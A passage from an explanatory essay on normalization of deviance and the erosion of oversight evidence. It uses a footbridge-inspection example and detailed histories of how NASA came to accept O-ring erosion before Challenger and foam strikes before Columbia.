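# Normalization of deviance and the gradual erosion of assurance

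## What assurance is and how it can weaken unnoticed

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people in an organization repeatedly judge a departure from their own standards acceptable until it counts as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986 with a flaw in its booster rockets that engineers had known about for years. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, reports that she went to the National Archives expecting to find managers who had broken the rules, but found that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to fly and consistently followed it. Writers on aviation and medicine have since adopted the term.

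The departure can be in a machine, such as a seal that burns when its designers meant it to stay untouched, or in the checking. Erosion of assurance here means the second case, in which the evidence behind an approval gradually weakens while the approval stays the same.

Suppose a town owns a steel footbridge over a railway, and every spring the town council votes to keep it open based on a one-page letter from the county's bridge inspector. In the first year, two technicians close the bridge for three days and test all forty of its main welds with ultrasound, which can reveal cracks below the surface. By the fifth year, they test ten welds picked at random, because none of the forty has ever shown a fault. By the eighth, a single inspector walks the deck and looks at whatever welds he can see, and in the tenth he works from photographs sent in by the painting contractor. By then the council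 has received ten identical letters and voted the same way each time. Nobody has lied to the council, and the bridge may be sound.

A short calculation shows what the council has lost. Suppose that each spring there is a 4 percent chance that one weld has cracked, and that ultrasound finds the crack nine times in ten if the technicians test the right weld. If *p* is the chance of a crack before an inspection and *d* is the chance that the inspection would find it, then the chance that a crack is there when the inspector finds nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. The values of *d* for the walk and the photographs are guesses, but any low value gives much the same result.

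| Year | Basis of the letter | Chance of finding a crack (*d*) | Chance of a hidden crack after a clean result | Wording of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ultrasound on 40 welds | 90% | 0.4% | "Inspected and fit for use" |
| 5 | Ultrasound on 10 welds | 22.5% | 3.1% | "Inspected and fit for use" |
| 8 | One inspector on the deck | 5% | 3.8% | "Inspected and fit for use" |
| 10 | Contractor's photographs | about 0% | about 4% | "Inspected and fit for use" |

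In the first year a clean letter cut the risk about tenfold. In the tenth the council could have voted without opening the envelope.

### The terms

The council in this example is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf others act and to whom they report. The inspector is an *overseer*, a person or body whose job is to check an organization for the principal. Regulators, auditors, boards and safety offices are all overseers. *Assurance* is a person's grounds for believing a report about something they cannot inspect themselves. For a council member who could not tell a good weld from a bad one, those grounds were forty ultrasound readings in the first year and a folder of photographs in the last.

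An *acceptance criterion* is the stated condition that a system, report or launch must meet before anyone approves it. For the footbridge, it might be that no main weld has a crack longer than three millimeters. All ten letters are consistent with that criterion, because the inspector knew of no such crack in any of the ten years. The criterion limits cracks without requiring any minimum effort to find them, so the council could keep applying it faithfully for the whole decade.

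A *waiver* is formal permission to proceed even though something fails a requirement. The inspector issues one if he finds a four-millimeter crack and signs a form that lets the bridge stay open until the repair crew comes in the autumn. This is a legitimate practice, and it at least leaves a record that somebody saw the crack and accepted it.

The *burden of proof* determines whether the evidence must come from those who say it is safe to proceed or from those who say it is not. Suppose an inspector's ultrasound machine breaks down halfway through testing a bridge. Given the same incomplete readings, the bridge stays shut if the rule requires him to show that it is safe, but people can walk across it if the rule requires him to show that it is dangerous.

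### Challenger and Columbia

Most of the thinking on this subject comes from two accidents involving the Space Shuttle, a reusable winged spacecraft (the orbiter) that took off attached to a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel booster rockets.

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th mission, killing all seven crew members. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster, where the seals had failed to contain hot gas. The commissioners also learned that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued on the eve of the launch against flying in the cold, and that NASA's senior launch officials did not know about their objections. According to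 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this discovery shifted the Commission's attention to NASA's management and chain of command. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that thirty days after the accident, Rogers called the procedure for deciding on a launch "clearly flawed." The commissioners then examined files going back to the 1970s and found that as damage to the seals appeared, first in tests and then in flight, NASA and Thiokol had raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

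Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, killing its crew of seven. Its science mission had met all its objectives. During the launch on 16 January, insulating foam had come off the external tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. On the way back, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's structure from inside. Under procedures drawn up after Challenger, NASA had the Columbia Accident Investigation Board in place within two hours of losing the signal. The Board's thirteen members thought early on that the accident was unlikely to be a random event. In their *Report Synopsis*, they called the management of the Shuttle program "as much a cause of the accident as the foam" and objected to investigations that blame only the last step in a complex process. Foam had struck orbiters on earlier flights, although the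 Shuttle's written design requirements did not allow the tank to shed any foam, as the Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) notes. The Board traced the history back more than thirty years, to the budget bargaining that had shaped the Shuttle.

### The flight readiness review

Before every Shuttle mission, NASA held a flight readiness review to certify that each part of the vehicle was fit to fly. According to the Rogers Commission, the contractors (Level IV) certified their hardware in writing to NASA's project managers (Level III), who endorsed it to the program manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston (Level II). About two weeks before launch, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight (Level I) chaired the final conference. Managers presented changes since the last mission, resolved and open problems, and any new waivers. They had to close the open items by a further meeting one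 day before launch.

Jesse Moore chaired the Level I conference for Challenger on 15 January 1986. He was in roughly the same position as the town council. He could not examine a booster joint himself, and his assurance consisted of what reached him through the levels below.

NASA's safety, reliability and quality assurance program was supposed to be what the Rogers Commission called a "watch dog" on engineering judgment. The Chief Engineer at headquarters had overall charge of the program and a staff of twenty. One of them spent a quarter of his time on this work for the Shuttle, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, the head of the program reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware.

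The Space Shuttle program provides a documented case similar to the footbridge. Until 1983, Level III managers had to report to Level II every problem with flight-critical hardware, along with trends and what they had done to resolve each problem. That year NASA limited the requirement to problems with hardware that several parts of the Shuttle shared or with the connections between parts. The director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson proposed the change, and explained after the accident that the old rules had not been productive for the Shuttle's "operational phase." (President Reagan had declared the Shuttle fully operational in July 1982, after four flights.) The commissioners found that none of Marshall's monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 had gone to Level II management. Technicians at Kennedy had also stopped inspecting the seals on site. Throughout this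 time NASA held a readiness review before every flight, and in 1985 it flew nine missions, more than in any previous year.

The parallel is imperfect because at least one check became more severe while others lapsed. Over the same period, NASA doubled the pressure at which technicians tested the booster joints for leaks. The commissioners came to suspect that the harsher test was damaging the joints, but an official who knew only about the increase could reasonably have taken it as a sign of greater care.

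Waivers were a routine part of the system. A component whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew did not meet NASA's fail-safe requirement and needed a waiver before it could fly. The booster joint had been in that category since December 1982. In July 1985, after a flight on which a main seal in one of the booster's nozzle joints had apparently failed, Marshall also imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. A chart that NASA officials gave the Rogers Commission lists "all new waivers since the last flight" among the things managers present at a readiness review. Yet Moore at Level I and Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Level II, knew of neither the constraint nor its waivers when they reviewed Challenger.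 A waiver leaves a record, but the record helps the principal only if it reaches them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* proposes moving control of requirements, and of waivers to them, from the people running the flights to an independent technical authority.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof shifted to the engineers who thought launching was unsafe. NASA expected about 26°F at launch time. On a telephone conference, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F, the coldest the seals had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said that he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers went off the line for half an hour and came back in favor of launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had objected, told the Rogers Commission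 that he had been unable to quantify his concerns and that, judging by the tone of the meeting, the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, the opposite of an ordinary readiness review. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because on Challenger one joint failed and the other five held.

Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in that discussion, remembered it differently. He testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his own thinking, and he and Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recalled a calm discussion that ended in a judgment call. But Lund had presented the recommendation against launching before he changed his position, and his explanation for the change agrees with Boisjoly's. He said that Thiokol had always had to defend its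 claim to be ready to fly, but that night it found itself trying to prove that the motor would not work. "I should have detected that, but I did not," he told the commissioners, and it took him several days to realize that the roles had switched.

### The question

Lund had the data in front of him and years of experience of how these meetings normally went, yet he missed a change that happened in a single evening. A decline that takes years is presumably harder to notice, and Moore, at the top, had much less information. Could people in Moore's position, who receive only the reports, recognize such a decline from inside while it is happening?

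Investigators cannot settle this just by showing that the evidence existed. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, agreed with the Rogers Commission that the trend in seal damage "just jumps off the page at you" once someone assembles the data and looks at it carefully. Nobody had assembled it before the accident. The commissioners did so afterwards, when they knew which of the Shuttle's many components had failed. The Columbia Board also knew the outcome, and it had a staff of more than 120, nearly seven months and over 30,000 documents.

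The restriction to reports matters because much of what reaches a principal is practically unverifiable reporting, meaning that the principal cannot check the important claims easily and quickly enough to affect the decision. The town council could check its letter by hiring its own technicians and closing the bridge for three days, but that is the work it relies on the inspector to do. Without doing that work, the council can notice a problem only from the letters or from something a member could learn by asking one simple question. In the sixth year, the useful question would have been how many welds the technicians had tested, but it is not obvious what in six identical letters would have prompted anyone to ask it.

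## How O-ring damage came to be accepted before Challenger

Vaughan uses "normalization of deviance" more narrowly than most people who have borrowed the term. She told the journalist Davies (1996), when her book came out, that members of an organization can come to see as "normal and acceptable" something that looks plainly deviant from outside. At NASA, the first deviation was in hardware, when the booster joint did not behave as its designers had predicted. The people responsible for the joint examined the damage, calculated that the joint could tolerate it, and flew again. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume, Vaughan stresses that this first acceptance set a precedent for later ones.

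Vaughan claims that NASA's engineers and managers came to accept the O-ring damage while following their procedures. Popular accounts of normalization of deviance usually leave this out. The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*, for example, describes people who drift into tolerating unacceptable practices, which makes the problem sound like laxity.

### The joint

Each booster was a steel tube full of solid fuel, built in segments that crews stacked at the launch site. Where two segments met, a steel tongue on the rim of one (the tang) slid into a slot on the rim of the other (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around this "field joint" and closed the gap between the metal faces. The primary ring was meant to seal the joint, and the secondary ring behind it was the backup. Another pair of rings sealed the joint between the motor case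 and the nozzle.

Putty filled the space between the burning fuel and the rings. At ignition, gas pressure was meant to push on the putty, compressing the air behind it and squeezing the primary ring into the gap. According to the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them. The original standard therefore allowed no damage. Under NASA's fail-safe requirement, the crew also had to be able to get home after any one failure.

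In 1977, long before the Shuttle flew, Thiokol tested a motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times its operating pressure. Its engineers had calculated that the gap in the joint would close under pressure. Instead, the tang and the clevis bent away from each other and the gap opened by as much as 0.052 inch, an effect engineers called joint rotation. Thiokol did not believe this would cause serious trouble and scheduled no tests to check.

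Engineers at Marshall disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos that his colleague John Miller signed in January 1978 and January 1979. Both warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. The commissioners found no reply to either memo. George Hardy, then Marshall's booster project manager, was sent a copy of the second. Seven years later he was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch Challenger in the cold.

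### Five approvals

After the Shuttle's second flight, STS-2, in November 1981, technicians took apart the recovered boosters and found that hot gas had eroded the primary ring of one field joint to a depth of 0.053 inch. No other recovered booster had deeper erosion of a field joint's primary ring. Thiokol suspected that small holes in the putty had focused the gas into a jet, and began testing better ways to apply the putty. Marshall did not log the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the Level I readiness review for the next mission. That mission flew in 1982, and its seals came back clean.

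In 1980, NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R (R for redundant), which meant that its complete failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor had passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Tests in May 1982 finally convinced Marshall's managers that they could not rely on the ring to seal at that point, and on 17 December 1982 Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1.

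The joint now broke the fail-safe rule, so NASA needed a reason to keep flying it. The main argument was that the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built, had a similar joint with only one ring. The new entry also said both rings would be in position at the moment of ignition, before the joint rotated. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two managers in Houston told investigators that NASA had approved it so the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and said the boosters had seemed among the least worrisome parts of the Shuttle.

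With the new rating, NASA formally accepted the risk of flying on a single seal, but many of the people who accepted it still believed the joint had two. Glynn Lunney, who had been the program manager in Houston at the time, testified that he had assumed both seals would work except when the parts' dimensions added up badly. Hardy and Mulloy thought the same. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long after December 1982.

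Erosion became officially acceptable in the spring of 1984. On the tenth flight, 41-B, in February, gas damaged the primary rings of a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its analysts calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inch, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch removed had still sealed. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, told Hardy that Thiokol had not properly shown how well an eroded ring would work and that its plans for solving the problem were "very weak." On 30 March, Level I nonetheless approved the next flight, 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." NASA had previously held that erosion should not happen, but it now expected erosion up to a calculated limit.

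On 5 April 1984, the day before 41-C flew, NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of the procedures for sealing the booster joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May but did not give its final answer until August 1985, after nine more flights. Meanwhile, engineers at NASA and Thiokol realized that their leak test was contributing to the damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed, and the air could blow holes in the putty. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 percent at the lowest test pressure to 56 percent at the next and 88 percent at the highest. NASA and Thiokol kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

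The fifteenth flight, 51-C, lifted off on 24 January 1985 with its seals at 53°F, the coldest so far. Four joints had problems. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time the heat affected a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who would later oppose the Challenger launch, inspected the hardware and found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal." Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a recap of every incident. In February, Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made the leak more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but that the condition, though "not desirable," was "acceptable." The Level I review approved the next flight partly because of "redundancy," although NASA had officially decided more than two years earlier that the joint was not redundant.

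The most serious warning came from a nozzle joint on 51-B, launched in April 1985. When technicians opened the joint on 25 June, they found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch, almost twice the maximum the analysts had given. Only the secondary ring had held, and gas had eroded 0.032 inch of it. Mulloy testified that this was "a new and significant event" that NASA did not understand. Marshall imposed the launch constraint that he later waived for flight after flight. At the Level I review on 2 July, the presenters blamed the leak test. Technicians had tested that joint at 100 pounds per square inch, and the proposed fix was to use 200 in future.

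Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joints too. She thought that if the analysis for the nozzle had been so wrong, the similar analysis for the field joints should be suspect. Mulloy replied that the leak test at 100 pounds had failed to reveal a primary ring that was never capable of sealing, and that technicians were already testing the field joints at 200 pounds. His answer was coherent, but he had explained one unexpected result in a way that left the rest of the analysis unchanged.

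A 1980 Marshall letter had defined a launch constraint as an open problem that stays in force until someone resolves it or gives sufficient reason to conclude that it will not occur on the next flight. Mulloy told the commissioners that a constraint only required him to "address" the problem at the readiness review, by presenting data on whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience and whether the earlier reasons for accepting it still held. Under his test, a flight could go ahead with further erosion expected, as long as the amount was familiar, whereas the letter's definition would have stopped it.

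In December 1985, Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a letter giving 17 reasons to close the erosion problems in the tracking system, although his colleagues were still working on a fix. When Chairman Rogers asked him why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it," and explained that Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months. Marshall's database listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor at Marshall, testified that they had rejected the request and that the entry was an error.

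### Vaughan's five steps

Vaughan found the same sequence repeating through these years:

1. Engineers see a signal of potential danger.
2. The organization acknowledges the danger in an official act.
3. Engineers and managers review the evidence.
4. The organization officially accepts the risk.
5. The Shuttle launches.

The approvals fit this sequence well, except for the first.

| Signal | Official acknowledgment | Evidence in the review | Official acceptance | Next launch |
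|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981: erosion of 0.053 inch | None in Marshall's tracking system | Thiokol's study of the putty | No discussion at Level I | STS-3, March 1982 |
| 1982: tests show the backup ring may not seal | Change to Criticality 1 | Titan III's record with one ring | Waiver, March 1983 | STS-6, April 1983 |
| February 1984: erosion in two joints | Problem report | Calculated limit and laboratory test | "Accepting the possibility" of erosion | 41-C, April 1984 |
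| January 1985: gas passes primary rings | Mulloy's request for a full recap | Thiokol's analysis, including the cold | "Not desirable but is acceptable" | 51-D, April 1985 |
| June 1985: failed primary ring, eroded backup | Launch constraint | Leak-test explanation | Waiver of the constraint | 51-F, July 1985 |

Each round of review started from the result of the previous one. In 1984, reviewers were comparing the rings with a calculated maximum for damage and with rings that had already flown, and no longer with a design that allowed no contact with hot gas. Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that NASA had raised the amount of erosion it would accept as it saw more of it, and had let the Shuttle fly even after damage exceeded the expected maximum. Mulloy agreed that this was true for the case in which the primary ring never sealed.

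The damage did not get steadily worse, which helps explain why each decision to accept it looked reasonable to the people involved. Vaughan's chapter describes three patterns of signals that misled them. Signals were *mixed* when a clean flight followed a damaged one, so that engineers thought they had fixed the problem. For example, two clean flights came just before 51-C. Signals were *weak* when the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Thiokol called the cold before 51-C the "worst case temperature change in Florida history," and people could reasonably expect not to see it again the following January. Signals became *routine* when they occurred so often that people thought the joint was behaving as predicted. In 1985, eight of the nine flights had some heat damage to a booster's joint seals.

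O-ring erosion was also one of many anomalies. In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that the Shuttle was an experimental vehicle, although NASA treated it as operational, and that many of its parts had anomalies on every mission. Someone who worked on it daily would have been more surprised by a mission without anomalies than by one with a scorched ring.

### Production pressure

Production pressure, the push to meet a schedule or budget while an organization decides whether something is safe, was present from the beginning of the booster program. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 even though its evaluators had ranked the company last of four bidders on design, development and verification. The selection officials decided that the technical weaknesses were easy to correct and that Thiokol's lower cost outweighed them.

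The pressure on Challenger's schedule was more visible. NASA first planned the mission for July 1985, then moved it to November and later to January (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006, *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response*). The launch then slipped from 22 January to the 23rd, the 26th and the 27th. On the 27th, high crosswinds and a problem with a hatch handle delayed it another day. By the time Thiokol's engineers raised their concerns about the cold, everyone involved had spent more than a month rescheduling the launch.

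Vaughan argues that Congress and the White House gave NASA too little money for its goals, and that the agency's technical culture from the Apollo moon program became a "culture of production," in which people valued efficiency, deadlines, the chain of command and obedience to rules. NASA still stopped flying for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not to thoroughly analyze a problem that looked ambiguous and that the vehicle seemed to be surviving. The schedule therefore raised the amount of evidence needed to stop a flight, without anyone having to decide to risk the astronauts' lives to meet it.

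The idea that schedule pressure influenced the managers without their knowing it is hard to test, because it predicts that they would sincerely deny it. Weeks and the two Houston managers, for example, disagreed about why he had signed his waiver, and the documents could support either version. Stronger evidence is that the pressure shaped decisions about the fix. At a briefing for headquarters in August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall called for an "accelerated pace" to eliminate the erosion, but also advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on it.

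### Mistake, flawed decision or gamble

The publisher of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015 edition) describes Vaughan's conclusion as "not skullduggery or misconduct but a disastrous mistake." She had started with the opposite theory because, she told Columbia Magazine, the Commission's report made it look as though NASA had "amoral, calculating managers." Halfway through a year of reading the testimony, she told Davies, she realized that actions she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules."

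The manager who waived a safety requirement six times in a row had the authority to do so under NASA's waiver procedure, although to an outsider this seems like breaking the rules. The Rogers Commission noted that the boosters also went through up to five successive briefings at Marshall before each flight. According to Vaughan, all these steps reassured people that they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

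The Commission was harsher. It called the launch decision "flawed" and judged that the officials who made it would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk because they had got away with it before, which Feynman compared to Russian roulette. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the Commission as finding that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and so had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

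Saying that managers knew or should have known that the joint was likely to fail combines two very different accusations. A manager who knew and launched anyway knowingly risked seven lives, whereas one who should have known may have been sincerely wrong, which is close to Vaughan's position. Many news reports after the accident made the first accusation.

Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules is convincing for the readiness reviews and waivers but too strong for reporting. The commissioners found that Marshall did not report launch constraints to Level II, although NASA's rules required it to. Marshall also failed to enter the 1981 erosion in its own tracking system. NASA processed the 1983 waiver outside the control board that normally handled changes to requirements, although representatives of the board signed it. These lapses do not show that anyone intended to deceive, and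 some may have been ordinary sloppiness.

### The night of 27 January

The telephone conference the night before the launch is the best test of these interpretations, because it was the only time engineers explicitly asked NASA not to fly.

Boisjoly and his colleagues worried that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. When the motor ignites, the joint starts to open, and the rings have a fraction of a second to follow the moving metal. Thiokol had estimated that the secondary ring would work during the first 170 thousandths of a second and that its chances fell after that. Cold makes rubber stiff, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack, and with a warm ring to using a sponge. If the primary ring sealed too slowly, the secondary ring might already be out of position when the gas reached it.

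Boisjoly had two kinds of evidence that cold impaired the O-rings. In a bench test in 1985, a ring kept contact with a moving metal surface at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. On 51-C, at 53°F, he had seen black grease over a 110-degree arc of one joint. Someone on the line pointed out that 61-A, launched at 75°F, had also had soot behind a ring. Boisjoly answered that there was less of it and it was not as dark. When NASA asked him to quantify the effect of temperature, he could not.

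Thiokol's charts and the discussion that followed dealt with the flights on which O-rings had been damaged, and these were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage, using data that had been on file before the launch. All four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage in a field joint, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had made this comparison, so managers could not have knowingly ignored the pattern. The decision to launch therefore seems more like a mistake than a gamble.

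Mulloy replied that NASA had been flying since 1982 on the assumption that only the primary ring would work, and that nothing in Thiokol's charts changed the reasons for accepting this. He mentioned two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although these used a test fixture, not a real joint. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, objected that he understood the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy said that limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55°F. McDonald thought this was "asinine," because so much fuel would barely cool in several hours even at a hundred below zero.

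Jerry Mason recalled that during Thiokol's half-hour private discussion, someone told the managers that a ring had sealed in tests with 0.125 inch cut out of it. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint on a notepad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both eventually gave up. Mason then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching. When the call resumed, Thiokol's Joseph Kilminster read out the reasons for launching, including that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

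The NASA managers' conduct that evening suggests that they did not expect a disaster. Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice and asked for its new recommendation in writing, and Reinartz invited objections. People who expected a disaster would have had little reason to give their opponents another chance to stop the launch. The case for a knowing gamble rests largely on a few remarks. In the most notorious, Mulloy asked Thiokol whether it expected NASA to wait until April to launch. He told the commissioners that the quotation was out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights without one. McDonald also warned Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified range, so they knew that an experienced person thought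 the launch was dangerous.

The Commission's explanation is better supported, but incomplete. Thiokol's objections never reached Moore or Aldrich, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the limit, though witnesses have an obvious reason to say this after an accident. The commissioners also found that Thiokol had reversed itself to please a major customer. These findings explain why the warning did not reach the top, and perhaps why Thiokol's managers gave way, but not why Mulloy and Hardy, who heard the whole argument, were unpersuaded.

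Vaughan's theory explains why Mulloy and Hardy treated the engineers' case as they had treated earlier ones, asking for measurements and checking whether the new data undermined the existing reasons for flying. Even Boisjoly, who had warned Thiokol's management about the joint in writing the previous summer, had partly accepted it. He testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly "under normal circumstances," meaning within the range of past flights.

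His qualification reveals a problem for her theory, though. For two years, NASA had justified flying with eroded rings by saying that the damage was within its experience. That night, Thiokol applied the same rule to temperature. The coldest seals that had flown were at 53°F, so Thiokol recommended against launching with colder ones. If NASA had simply been following its habits, it should have found this argument familiar and persuasive. Instead, its managers demanded proof that cold would cause a failure, and Mulloy cited motor tests at 40°F to show that they had experience with lower temperatures. Those motors were tested lying on their sides, after technicians had smoothed out the putty, which they could not do on the launch pad.

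The most natural explanation is that the schedule, or irritation at a late objection, led the managers to apply their rule selectively. Their conduct that evening would then be worse than ordinary rule-following, but it would not imply that anyone believed the joint would fail. When asked afterwards why he had not told Aldrich about the argument, Mulloy said that no launch criterion had been violated and no waiver had been needed. He said he still considered it an issue for his own level, and one "that had been resolved."

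## How foam strikes came to be accepted before Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, set up a safety office at headquarters and flew 87 missions without losing another crew. On most of them, the external tank shed pieces of its insulating foam. The Shuttle's designers had prohibited this because they considered it dangerous, but by the end of 2002 the program's managers thought of it mainly as a cause of repair work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces the change flight by flight.

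### The requirement and the counts

The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, ice would have formed on its surface and broken off at launch. Machines sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam, and workers shaped thicker pieces by hand around certain fittings. Two of these pieces, the bipod ramps, covered the forward struts that held the orbiter to the tank.

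The written specification allowed the tank to lose nothing from its critical zone during ascent except material that normally wore away in the heat. The rule was strict because the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so soft that a lightly pressed thumbnail would mark them. The tiles were only required to withstand an impact of 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a nickel dropped six inches.

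The Shuttle's first flight, in April 1981, broke the rule. Columbia returned with 16 tiles missing and 148 damaged, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident* (2003), and NASA eventually replaced more than 300. Engineers said afterwards that if they had known how much debris would hit the orbiter, they would have had trouble clearing Columbia to fly.

NASA has images from 79 of the 113 missions it flew through Columbia's last, and they show foam loss on 65. For the missions without images, the Board inferred foam loss from pits in the tiles. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits, 31 of them more than an inch across.

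The left bipod ramp lost foam on at least seven missions. Only 72 missions had pictures good enough to show that ramp, so the rate was about one in ten. No picture showed a loss from the right ramp. Five of the seven losses were on Columbia, which had carried cameras facing the tank earlier than most of the fleet. NASA had pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but from only 14 of Discovery's 30. Before the Board realized this, it thought NASA had missed an obvious pattern. Nobody at NASA had noticed two of the losses, in 1992 and 1994, until the Board told the agency to review its images.

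### From hazard to maintenance

In 1986, program manager Arnold Aldrich described foam strikes to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the Shuttle program handled risk. He said that large pieces had hit an orbiter, and that engineers had traced the damage to the tank and discussed what they could accept.

The main safeguard was the In-Flight Anomaly. Once managers gave an event this status, a designated NASA organization had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly. Until October 2002, NASA gave this status to every loss of bipod foam it noticed, but its reasons for closing foam anomalies became weaker.

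| Flight | What investigators found | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19-by-12-inch piece missing from the left ramp | Closed after tile repairs, with no mention of correcting the foam |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Missing foam, including part of the left ramp | Closed with trapped gas as the suspected cause; engineers made vent holes |
| STS-35, December 1990 | About ten bare areas on the tank | "Not a safety-of-flight concern" |
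| STS-42, January 1992 | Two gaps, 8 to 12 inches across | Next mission flew before NASA closed the anomaly |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26-by-10-inch piece missing; largest area of tile damage to date | "Accepted flight risk" |
| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam missing from other parts of the tank | "In-family" |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits, 109 of them over an inch | Closed after ten more missions, at an "acceptable level" |

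After STS-7, NASA repaired the damaged tiles without addressing the cause of the damage. This approach came easily because NASA had always expected to replace tiles between flights and had budgeted for it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considers treating foam damage as part of the same maintenance "a small and logical next step." Managers first called foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how long an orbiter took to prepare for its next flight, at a readiness review in early 1990.

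NASA introduced the term "in-family" after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. A problem was in-family if NASA had previously experienced, analyzed and understood it. NASA had experienced foam loss but did not understand it. Tests after the Columbia accident indicated that two mechanisms NASA had blamed for the loss could not work in a real launch. The definition also allowed the program to approve out-of-limits performance as in-family, so managers could treat a violation of the specification as normal.

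The other labels were equally loose. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA could not eliminate and thought unlikely to recur, a poor fit for foam loss, which happened on most flights. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that there was no threat. After STS-50, one office called the foam loss an accepted risk and another said it was not a safety issue. Both closed their paperwork without having to reconcile the two labels.

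On STS-87, small pieces of foam began coming off earlier in the launch than usual, after NASA had changed the gas it used to make some of the foam in order to reduce its use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Managers classified the damage as "out-of-family," and over nine missions engineers thinned the foam and added vent holes. Managers closed the anomaly when the shedding had fallen to a level they considered acceptable. The Board points out that the fixes had only returned the shedding to its earlier level. The original limit was zero, but by 2000 NASA was accepting the usual amount of debris.

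### STS-112 and the decision to keep flying

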